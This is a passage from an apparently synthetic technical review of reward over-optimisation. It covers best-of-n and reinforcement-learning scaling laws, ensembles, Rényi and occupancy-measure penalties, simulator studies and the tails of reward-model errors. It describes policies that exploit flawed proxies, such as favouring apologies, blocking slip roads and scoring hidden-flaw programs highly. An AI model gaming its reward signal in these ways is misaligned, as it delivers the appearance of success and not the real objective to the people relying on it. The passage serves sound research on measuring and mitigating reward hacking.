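OpenAI describes a way to estimate the average true objective V under best-of-n, for every n up to N, from a single pool of N samples. The method ranks the samples by the proxy U, from worst to best, and adds up their V values, each weighted by the share of all possible groups of n samples in which that sample has the highest U. For the sample with rank i, this share is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For N = 4 and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

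### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues took all their models from the GPT-3 family. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons, always labelling the response with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no random noise.

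Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold scores followed

V = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n, and

V = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. In the normal case, V rises in proportion to d without ever falling, so α describes the part of the curve that the normal case can explain, and β describes the decline.

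Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where V = α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where V = βd. The two curves decline at different rates, as the table shows.

| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Best-of-n: V as a share of its peak | Reinforcement learning: V as a share of its peak |
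|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 7.4 | −1.95 | 0 |

A designer who goes to twice the divergence at which the gain peaks therefore loses less than a fifth of that gain with either method. At four times the peak divergence, a designer using best-of-n loses all of it.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite, whereas if V is normal with variance 1 under π₀, no policy can raise its mean by more than √2 · d. They acknowledged the problem but kept the formula because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

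OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before V began to fall. Most practical uses of best-of-n apply much less optimisation pressure, but best-of-n can still compete with reinforcement learning at low divergence. In WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because best-of-64 could visit many more websites.

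Because KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, Gao and colleagues also plotted V against U. The two methods looked much more alike on this plot. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in U for the same gain in V, but it reached a higher peak V.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all proxy sizes, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in β can matter a lot. If α were 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raise V at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

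More comparisons also raised V and reduced over-optimisation, although α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. With about 2,000 comparisons or fewer, proxies of every size were close to chance, and repeating the data barely helped. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons involved the same amount of training as those four passes but gave 0.655, so the proxies were limited by how much information they had about V rather than by the amount of training. Larger proxies did not need many fewer comparisons than small ones to cross the 2,000-comparison threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention that some of their internal results contradicted this.

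Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, V started higher and rose less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between U and V was nearly the same. They compared only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones.

The widely used KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence and raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but it did not measurably raise V at that divergence. In effect, it worked like early stopping, since a designer could have got the same V by ending an unpenalised run at the right moment. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so even the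 runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. Suppose a designer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d) + β · d · log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four stages would raise V from 1.36 to about 3.2. This gain is calculated, not measured, and the calculation must fail for large k because it relies on the formula's infinite slope near zero.

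### Newer models and more comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n part of the design with current models and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

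The highest V that each proxy reached rose almost linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This makes a threshold near 2,000 comparisons unlikely. If the highest V had stayed flat up to that point and then risen linearly with √(log M), the fit would have explained only about 96%.

But log M explained 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy the tests could not separate it from √(log M). Without label noise, the results for the two larger proxies favour √(log M). Repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons under √(log M) and 150 million under log M. Under either form, each further gain of the same size in V requires multiplying the amount of data.

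Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain from any policy. They assume that the values of V for different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Then

gain in V ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))).

The KL part is the usual limit for a normal V. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The policy can therefore at most pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses in the data. With p = 0.01, the limit set by the data is 3.3 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 for a million. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM).

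This theory explains a plateau but not a decline. It assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of V from the data, so extra optimisation pressure neither helps nor harms. A trained reward model can be a much worse estimate. The independence assumption also fits the experiment poorly. The test prompts were all new, so none of the test responses appeared in the training comparisons, and if the values of different responses were independent, the proxy could not have helped. The proxies worked because they generalised across prompts, which the theory represents only through p.

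The experiment covers less than the 2022 study in two ways. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, although they got similar fits when they reweighted the same responses by exponential tilting. They also defined the peak as the highest V for any n up to 8,192, or 8 nats, so V might still have been rising at that limit for some proxies.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference methods fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate proxy. Under exponential tilting, U(y) equals β · log w(y) plus a constant, where w is the density ratio, so β · log w can serve as the score. The policy is then its own proxy, which a designer might hope is harder to exploit.

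In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also found over-optimisation. Their stand-in for V was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to those in the dataset. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the 2022 formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall on the scale of d, but they don't show which formula is right.

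Longer responses were one likely cause of over-optimisation, since weaker models and those held closer to π₀ relied more on simple features such as length. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length to the training objective, but the policy could still exploit other errors, and over-optimisation persisted and may have become worse.

### Runs that do not follow the curve

The 2022 formulas each allow only one peak, but Khalaf and colleagues found proxies in their calibration runs that did not fit this pattern. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and their gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with and without random noise in 25% of the labels, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

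With many proxies, V showed the familiar rise and then fall as n increased, and the pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels or less data. With others, V fell from the first increase in n, so the best policy was π₀. With some proxies trained on 20,000 or 80,000 noisy comparisons, V fell or stayed flat over low and medium values of n and then rose. A designer who stopped increasing n when V first fell would have missed the later rise. Khalaf and colleagues do not explain this third pattern.

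The fitted formulas may describe the average proxy of a given size well, but a designer has to deploy a particular proxy, and only judgements of that proxy's own outputs can show where its hacking threshold lies. In the cases where V rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with λ chosen from the gold scores reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew.

Khalaf and colleagues also ran a controlled test with 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They made the proxy equal to the true score except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. At that n, ordinary best-of-n picks from the reversed region more than 90% of the time.

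### Ensembles and unfamiliar responses

A designer can also train several proxies and combine their scores. If each proxy's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k proxies has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five proxies reduces the variance to 0.6, but no number of proxies can bring it below 0.5. Averaging reduces the errors that proxies make separately, but not the ones they share. Proxies trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, such as a preference for long answers.

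Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation, citing experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. The title of the Eisenstein paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, is consistent with the calculation above.

Yu and colleagues propose a penalty on unfamiliar responses that needs only one reward model and a small extra network. They tested it on questions with known answers, without a gold model, so V was whether the answer was correct. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 responses to each question. They trained the extra network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

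| Selection by | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: n = 512 | MATH-500: best n | MATH-500: n = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best n | BigBench-Hard: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement, but this is a relative gain, comparing the combined method at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. When both use 512 samples, the difference is 9.6 percentage points. They also say that accuracy rises steadily with n, but their table shows it falling from 82.6% to 81.1%.

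On the other two datasets, the designer would have done better to ignore the reward model and choose the most familiar response. The combined method still lost 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard between its best n and n = 512. A fixed penalty can't compensate for a reward model that is wrong about most of a task, and the designer needs some correct answers to detect this.

The penalty seems to work partly by favouring responses in the expected format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model gave a top score to a long, wrong answer that also ignored the formatting instructions, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom of 1,000 candidates. The penalty helps when good answers look alike, but it could lower the ranking of the best answer if that answer is unusual.

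The extra network also has to predict the reward model's internal features poorly on unfamiliar responses. Versions that predicted the features more accurately tended to give worse selection, probably because they were accurate on unfamiliar responses too. When Yu and colleagues replaced those features with the output of a random network, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, so the learned features evidently carry some information about where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

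### Rényi penalties with artificial heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a Rényi penalty protects V better than a KL penalty when the proxy has a heavy tail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps. The proxy was a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, and a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series stood in for V. The proxy's ordinary scores looked light-tailed, so they made the tail heavy by replacing each score U with

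sign(U) · |U|^κ, where κ was 6, 8 or 10.

With κ = 8, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. The ranking stays the same, but a few high scores dominate training.

With a KL penalty, U kept rising as the policy moved away from π₀, but the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold score levelled off after rising instead of collapsing. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference when they added heavy-tailed noise to the scores and when they trained a policy to find token strings to which the reward model wrongly gave very high scores.

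The runs support the Rényi theorem's prediction but do not fully isolate the effect of the tail. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 throughout. For any policy, the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the same β restrains the policy more strongly under the Rényi penalty. Some of the extra stability may therefore come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape. Comparing the penalties with each at its own best β would settle this.

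The artificial tail also differs from the errors a designer should worry about most. Raising scores to a power exaggerates differences already present in the proxy's scores, and the designer could undo this by using ranks instead of scores. Best-of-n would not be affected. A natural heavy tail might come from a few strange outputs that the proxy ranks far too highly, and using ranks would leave those outputs at the top. The experiment shows how the two penalties respond to extreme scores, but it gives no evidence that such scores are common in ordinary training.

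### Errors in the gold model

A gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. If G is the gold score, the full error is

X = (U − G) + (G − V),

and the experiments measure only U − G. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. A proxy trained on gold labels learns the gold model's mistakes as though they were part of the goal, so optimising U tends to increase both errors.

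Suppose V is normal with variance 1, and the two errors are independent and normal, each with variance 0.5. An option with U = 4 then has an expected gold score of 3 but an expected V of 2, so the plotted curve would show half the true shortfall.

One question in the experiments of Gao and colleagues was what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned an explanation of how potholes let water through and damage passing vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55. The extra optimisation raised the gold score, but most people would say it did not improve the answer.

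Shared errors are especially likely when the models are related. In the 2022 study, the policy, the proxies and the gold model all came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies, which reduces the overlap in errors but may not remove it, since reward models from different families can learn the same human biases. Zhang and colleagues did not use their gold model to label the proxy's training data, so the proxy could not copy the gold model's mistakes directly. But this makes the gap between the proxy and gold scores harder to interpret, because the two models may have learned from people with different preferences.

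The later part of each curve is the least certain. Strong optimisation produces outputs unlike the gold model's training data, so the gold model's scores become less reliable where V is supposed to be falling. The decline is still real, since people judged the over-optimised summaries in the 2020 study to be worse, and the fall from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard was measured by counting correct answers, without a gold model.

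## Experiments in simulated environments

In a simulator, the designer writes the true objective V as a formula, so researchers can calculate it exactly at every level of optimisation pressure. They don't need a gold model, whose errors might distort the results. The agent trains only on the proxy U, and researchers use V afterwards to measure what the training achieved.

People still choose the formula. Two of the studies below use the same simulator of a diabetic patient. In one, V is the cost of treatment and U is medical risk. In the other, V is the patient's health and U gives priority to the cost of insulin. Researchers can use a simulator to learn how a given error affects training, but not how often designers make that error.

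### Nine flawed proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for four simulators, and later researchers adopted several of them as standard tests. In the traffic simulator, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulator, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of COVID restrictions each day. In the glucose simulator, it gives insulin every five minutes, and in the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane.

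Some proxies contain the right terms in the wrong proportions. Others measure a different quantity from the intended one, and one measures a suitable quantity in too few places. Pan and colleagues increased the optimisation pressure mainly by enlarging the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Does V fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
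| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Proportions | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Proportions | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Place | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Proportions | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
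| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Proportions | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Quantity | No |
| Glucose | Uses medical risk instead of cost | Quantity | Yes, gradually |

Only one of the four proxies with wrong proportions did harm, compared with four of the other five. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a flawed proxy can be harmless over a wide range of optimisation pressure.

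The abrupt drops came from changes of strategy. In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and U is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road, which let the more numerous motorway cars keep their speed but left the drivers on the slip road stuck. This raised both the average speed and the average commuting time.

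In the epidemic task, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network scored well on health and the economy. It scored badly on V because V also counts the political cost of imposing restrictions before the public sees much illness.

The glucose result was more gradual. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks used enough extra insulin to make treatment more expensive overall.

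A designer who extrapolated V from small networks would not have predicted the abrupt drops. A rule that stops optimisation when V falls would act only after the harmful policy existed, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a hospital.

Other kinds of optimisation pressure produced similar results. In Riverraid, where the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, enlarging the network did not lower V, but V rose and then fell as training continued. When the traffic agent could control its acceleration more precisely, V fell while the proxy score U stayed roughly constant. More testing for infection in the epidemic task also lowered V slightly, with no clear effect on U, so the decline could not be detected from U in either task.

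### Correlation and detection

The proxies were plausible. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between U and V over 30 complete runs, using a version of each agent from the first 1% of training and the version with the highest U. The correlation was negative in only one of the four tasks they examined, which used speed as a proxy for commuting time. In the other three, training lowered the correlation but left it high, and V still fell in some of them. The negatively correlated proxy did the most harm, and the most highly correlated ones did none.

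They also tested whether a designer could recognise a bad policy without measuring V. The designer has a trusted policy, usually a small or medium-sized network, and compares its choices with those of an unknown policy in the states the unknown policy visits. One detector used the average difference between the two policies' choices, and another used the gap between the smallest and largest differences. The table gives the chance that each detector ranks a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, which would be 50% for a detector that guessed.

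| Task | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, wrong proportions | 81% | 76% |
| Junction, speed measured in too few places | 75% | 57% |
| Junction, speed instead of commuting time | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong proportions | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 60% | 88% |

Neither detector was reliable across all five tasks. To choose between them, a designer would need to know in advance whether the bad policy differed a little all the time or a lot at a few moments. The samples were also small. The epidemic task had six bad policies and seven good ones, so 88% means the detector ranked 37 of 42 pairs correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their values of V and excluded the ambiguous ones, which made detection easier than it would be in practice.

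### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues used the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators to test whether penalties for moving away from π₀ prevent the harm. They added a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, every tomato appears watered, so U is high but V is not.

In the three larger simulators, π₀ was a network that imitated a standard model of human driving, an established insulin controller, or a mixture of real and hand-written epidemic policies. In the tomato world, π₀ was a policy trained on V that acted at random 10% of the time.

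U and V were positively correlated under π₀ in every environment, even for speed and commuting time, where Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation across individual states and actions under human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues measured it across complete runs by agents in training. The sign of a correlation can evidently depend on such choices, so the designer has to measure it under the policy from which optimisation will start.

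Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions, the usual kind in language-model training, with penalties on occupancy measures, for either states alone or state-action pairs. They tried each with KL and chi-squared divergence. The table gives the median V (higher is better) over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
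|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: π₀ | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| On U, without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
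| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| On V itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, V fell far below its starting value in every environment. Laidlaw and colleagues chose training settings that would produce this result, so the runs test the penalties but do not show how common over-optimisation is.

Action penalties prevented nearly all of the harm but often improved little on π₀. In traffic, they closed about 70% of the gap between π₀ and an agent trained on V. In the glucose task, they did no better than π₀, and in the epidemic task only KL did better, by a negligible amount. In Carey's experiments, too, quantilisers seldom did much better than plain imitation.

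Occupancy penalties did better, as the theory suggests. With chi-squared divergence over state-action pairs, they closed 84% of the gap in traffic and 86% in the glucose task. The best kind of occupancy varied by task. Comparing states alone worked best in the epidemic task, but in traffic it hardly improved on π₀ with chi-squared divergence. With KL divergence, its median in traffic was good but its standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have failed badly.

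The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less than the choice between actions and occupancy. Chi-squared was much better only in the tomato world, and KL had the best result in the epidemic task.

No penalty closed more than 21% of the gap in the epidemic task. U omits political cost in that task, so a penalty for leaving π₀ can help only by keeping the agent near behaviour that already partly reflects that cost.

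In the tomato environment, two agents trained on U did better than one trained on V, so training on V does not set a true upper limit. A likely explanation is that π₀ had itself learned from V, and penalising the agent for departing from π₀ gave it information about V that U lacked.

### Choosing the coefficient

These results depend on choosing the right coefficient. In the traffic task, a chi-squared action penalty gave V = −1.29 thousand with a coefficient of 0.0001, but −50.84 thousand with 0.00004. The state-action occupancy penalty still worked at 0.00004, but some runs failed at 0.00002, and the median fell to −54.35 thousand at 0.00001.

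In the glucose task, the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy could be too weak or too strong.

| Coefficient | V (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −164.0 |
| 0.0025 | −93.3 |
| 0.005 | −55.2 |
| 0.01 | −47.5 |
| 0.025 | −50.9 |
| 0.05 | −113.3 |

With the chi-squared penalty, only coefficients from 0.005 to 0.025 beat π₀, which scored −72.6. The corresponding KL penalty also worked over a fivefold range, from 0.006 to 0.03, so chi-squared was no easier to tune here.

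The failure at 0.05 is surprising because this coefficient equals one standard deviation of U, the most cautious setting that the chi-squared bound can require. A policy that maximised the penalised objective could not do worse than π₀ if the correlation was at all positive. Probably either training failed to maximise that objective or the network that estimates the divergence was inaccurate.

In theory, the coefficient for this penalty should be √(1 − r²) standard deviations of U, where r is the correlation between U and V. The best coefficient in the traffic, glucose and tomato tasks was 0.2 standard deviations, which matches the formula only if r is 0.98. If r were 0.6, the formula would give 0.8. A smaller coefficient than the formula gives can work because the actual case may not be the worst one the correlation allows.

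Someone who doesn't know r could try several coefficients and keep the one that gives the highest V, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues chose theirs. But this uses a lot of information about V. For each chi-squared penalty, they measured V for five runs at each of seven coefficients. A designer who can measure V that many times could also use the measurements to improve the proxy.

In practice, they also had to limit the penalty on any one state-action pair, because training without a limit failed with numerical errors. In the epidemic task the limit was 0.1, or 1.25 standard deviations of U. An exploit that raised U by more than this at each step could still outweigh the penalty, even in states that π₀ never visited. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results very little, so the agents had probably found no such exploit.

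### The same comparison in a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of V. This experiment has the gold-model problem, which does not arise in simulators. They did not train a policy on the gold score for comparison because they found that a policy could exploit that score too.

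The gold score was 16.37 for π₀ and 9.16 after training without a penalty. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. The chi-squared penalty's more useful advantage was that it was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient. It scored higher than π₀ at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. At the next lower coefficient, 0.008, the KL score dropped to 12.73.

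GPT-4o mini then compared the trained models' responses with those of π₀. It chose the chi-squared model's responses 52.8% of the time in the median of five runs, with a range of 52.0% to 54.0%. For the KL model, the median was 51.5%, but the range was 11.9% to 53.8%, and one run had clearly over-optimised.

That failure is barely visible in the gold scores. Their standard deviation over the five KL runs was only 0.27, so no run can have scored more than about 0.8 below the median of 16.81. If the win rates describe the same runs, the failed policy's gold score was almost as high as π₀'s, although π₀ won nearly every comparison under the other judge. A designer who relied on the gold score alone could have deployed the failed policy.

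### Training against the worst case

Liu and colleagues tested their max-min method in the same five environments. They trained each agent for the worst V that has correlation r with U, and compared it with agents trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They chose r without using V, by trying several values and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case return.

| Environment | Chosen r | Penalty weight, √(1 − r²)/r |
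|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Epidemic | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 0.5 |

These weights are far above the 0.2 that worked best for Laidlaw and colleagues in three of the environments, although the max-min penalty applies them to a smaller quantity. The chosen values are not estimates of the true correlation, because a higher r raises the guarantee whether or not U is that closely related to V. The search can therefore find a setting that trains well, but it can't measure how good the proxy is.

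The max-min agents had the best worst-case returns and were competitive on the actual V. The first result is partly to be expected, because only these agents trained for the worst case. The second is more informative, since it suggests that the extra caution reduced performance on V only slightly.

In a fairer test on the traffic and epidemic tasks, Liu and colleagues varied the true objective by drawing 1,000 sets of weights on the features of V at each of several correlations with the proxy. The max-min agents had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Their advantage shrank as the correlation fell, since a weakly correlated proxy gives any method little information about V.

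The version that assumes V is a weighted sum of known features did best when the adversary could use only the features in U. It did worse when the adversary could also use features in V but not in U, such as political cost. The unrestricted version lost very little in that test.

Part of the improvement over the older method came from better estimates of the density ratio. When Liu and colleagues kept the older objective but trained the estimating network more thoroughly, the agent spent much less time in states that π₀ never visits, and its worst-case return improved. However, their worst-case figures exclude any run that reached such a state, because the correlation puts no limit on V there, and they report the time spent in those states separately. They found no such states in the epidemic and glucose runs, but they warn that the network may have missed them.

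For the language model, they also tested an ensemble of reward models. It improved only slightly on π₀ and had a lower worst-case return than the max-min agent. The two approaches could be combined by using an ensemble as the proxy in the max-min objective.

### Random decision processes

Hand-built tasks can't show how often over-optimisation occurs, because researchers choose them to demonstrate it. Karwowski and colleagues instead generated environments and reward functions at random. The environments included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, paths beside a cliff, branching trees, and decision processes with random transitions between as many as 512 states.

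In each environment, they drew two random reward functions and used one as V. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from nearly identical to V to unrelated to it. For example, if the two functions were perpendicular and of equal length, an equal mixture would be at an angle of 45 degrees to V. They optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure.

Across all four kinds of environment, V fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, counting drops of any size. This share depends on the mix of good and bad proxies, so it is not an estimate for the proxies that designers actually use. It does show that over-optimisation can occur without a clever exploit or a carefully constructed trap. Drops were less severe when the agent gave most weight to immediate rewards.

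The stopping rule based on the angle between U and V gave up so much reward because V never fell in about 81% of these cases, where stopping early could only lose reward. The loss was smaller when the angle was small, and it hardly depended on which of two methods the researchers used to apply optimisation pressure.

The exact version of the rule follows the path of steepest increase in U, which requires a calculation over all deterministic policies. With 512 states and four actions, there are 4⁵¹² of these, too many to compute, so the experiments used an approximate path. A designer with a larger system would have to estimate both the occupancy measures and the angle.

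## The error measured in reward signals now in use

Simulators and random reward functions can't show what errors real reward signals contain. To apply the tail theorems to a real reward model, a designer needs to know whether the error X has a heavy tail and whether it depends on the true objective V. Both are hard to measure, because researchers can calculate the proxy U for any text but can learn V for only a few texts.

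### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test. One was a Pythia-based OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had written. The Llama texts are more relevant to the theorems, because a chat model is a more realistic π₀ than a generator of random tokens.

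The researchers used probability plots, which set the sorted scores against the values that a standard distribution would give. On a normal plot, normal scores form a straight line, and the right-hand end curves upwards if high scores are too common for a normal distribution. On an exponential plot, a heavy tail gets steeper without limit, while a tail lighter than exponential bends downwards.

They also used the Hill estimator, which measures how fast a power-law tail falls. It takes the k largest scores, x₁ to x_k, and the next score below them, s, and calculates

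H = (1/k) · Σ log(xᵢ / s).

If P(X > x) falls as x⁻ᵃ, H settles near 1/a. For a = 3, H is about 0.33 whether we use the top 10% of scores or the top 0.1%. For a standard normal distribution, H is about 0.29 for the top 10%, 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%, and keeps falling. Researchers therefore plot H against k and look for a level stretch, which would suggest a power law.

Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked light-tailed on every measure. They were close to normal, the exponential plot bent downwards, and H never settled. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were also close to normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier on the exponential plot. H was about 0.20 for the highest scores, which would match a = 5, but it fluctuated for lower ones. A single value of H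 means little here anyway, because reward-model scores have no natural zero and adding a constant to every score changes H.

If π₀ produced a wildly overrated text once in 100,000 draws, a sample of 16,000 texts would contain none 85% of the time, but best-of-60,000 sampling would draw at least one 45% of the time.

To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored only 2.24, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. If scores were normally distributed, keeping only outputs above a threshold would raise the average by almost five standard deviations at the same divergence. The search found no sequence that would let a policy raise its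 average score substantially at a low KL divergence, though it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

### From the score to the error

If U is light-tailed, no policy can raise it without limit at a vanishing KL divergence, regardless of X's tail. But the theorem that V keeps rising requires the stronger condition that X itself is light-tailed and independent of V.

Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that X is light-tailed too, because heavy tails in V and X can cancel out. This happens automatically when a proxy fails to detect rare disasters. Suppose a program with a hidden security flaw scores 2, like any competent program, but its true value V is −1,000, so the error X is 1,002. If such disasters give V a heavy lower tail, X has a matching heavy upper tail, and U has neither. Selection for high U neither favours these programs nor filters them out.

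The assumption that the error is independent of V is harder to defend. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. Apologies are probably most common in responses that fail to do what the user asked, so this error would tend to be largest where V is low.

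*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this kind of dependence affects exponential tilting. In the notation used here, the probability of an output with true value v becomes proportional to

P₀(V = v) · exp(v/β) · m(v), where m(v) = E_π₀[exp(X/β) | V = v].

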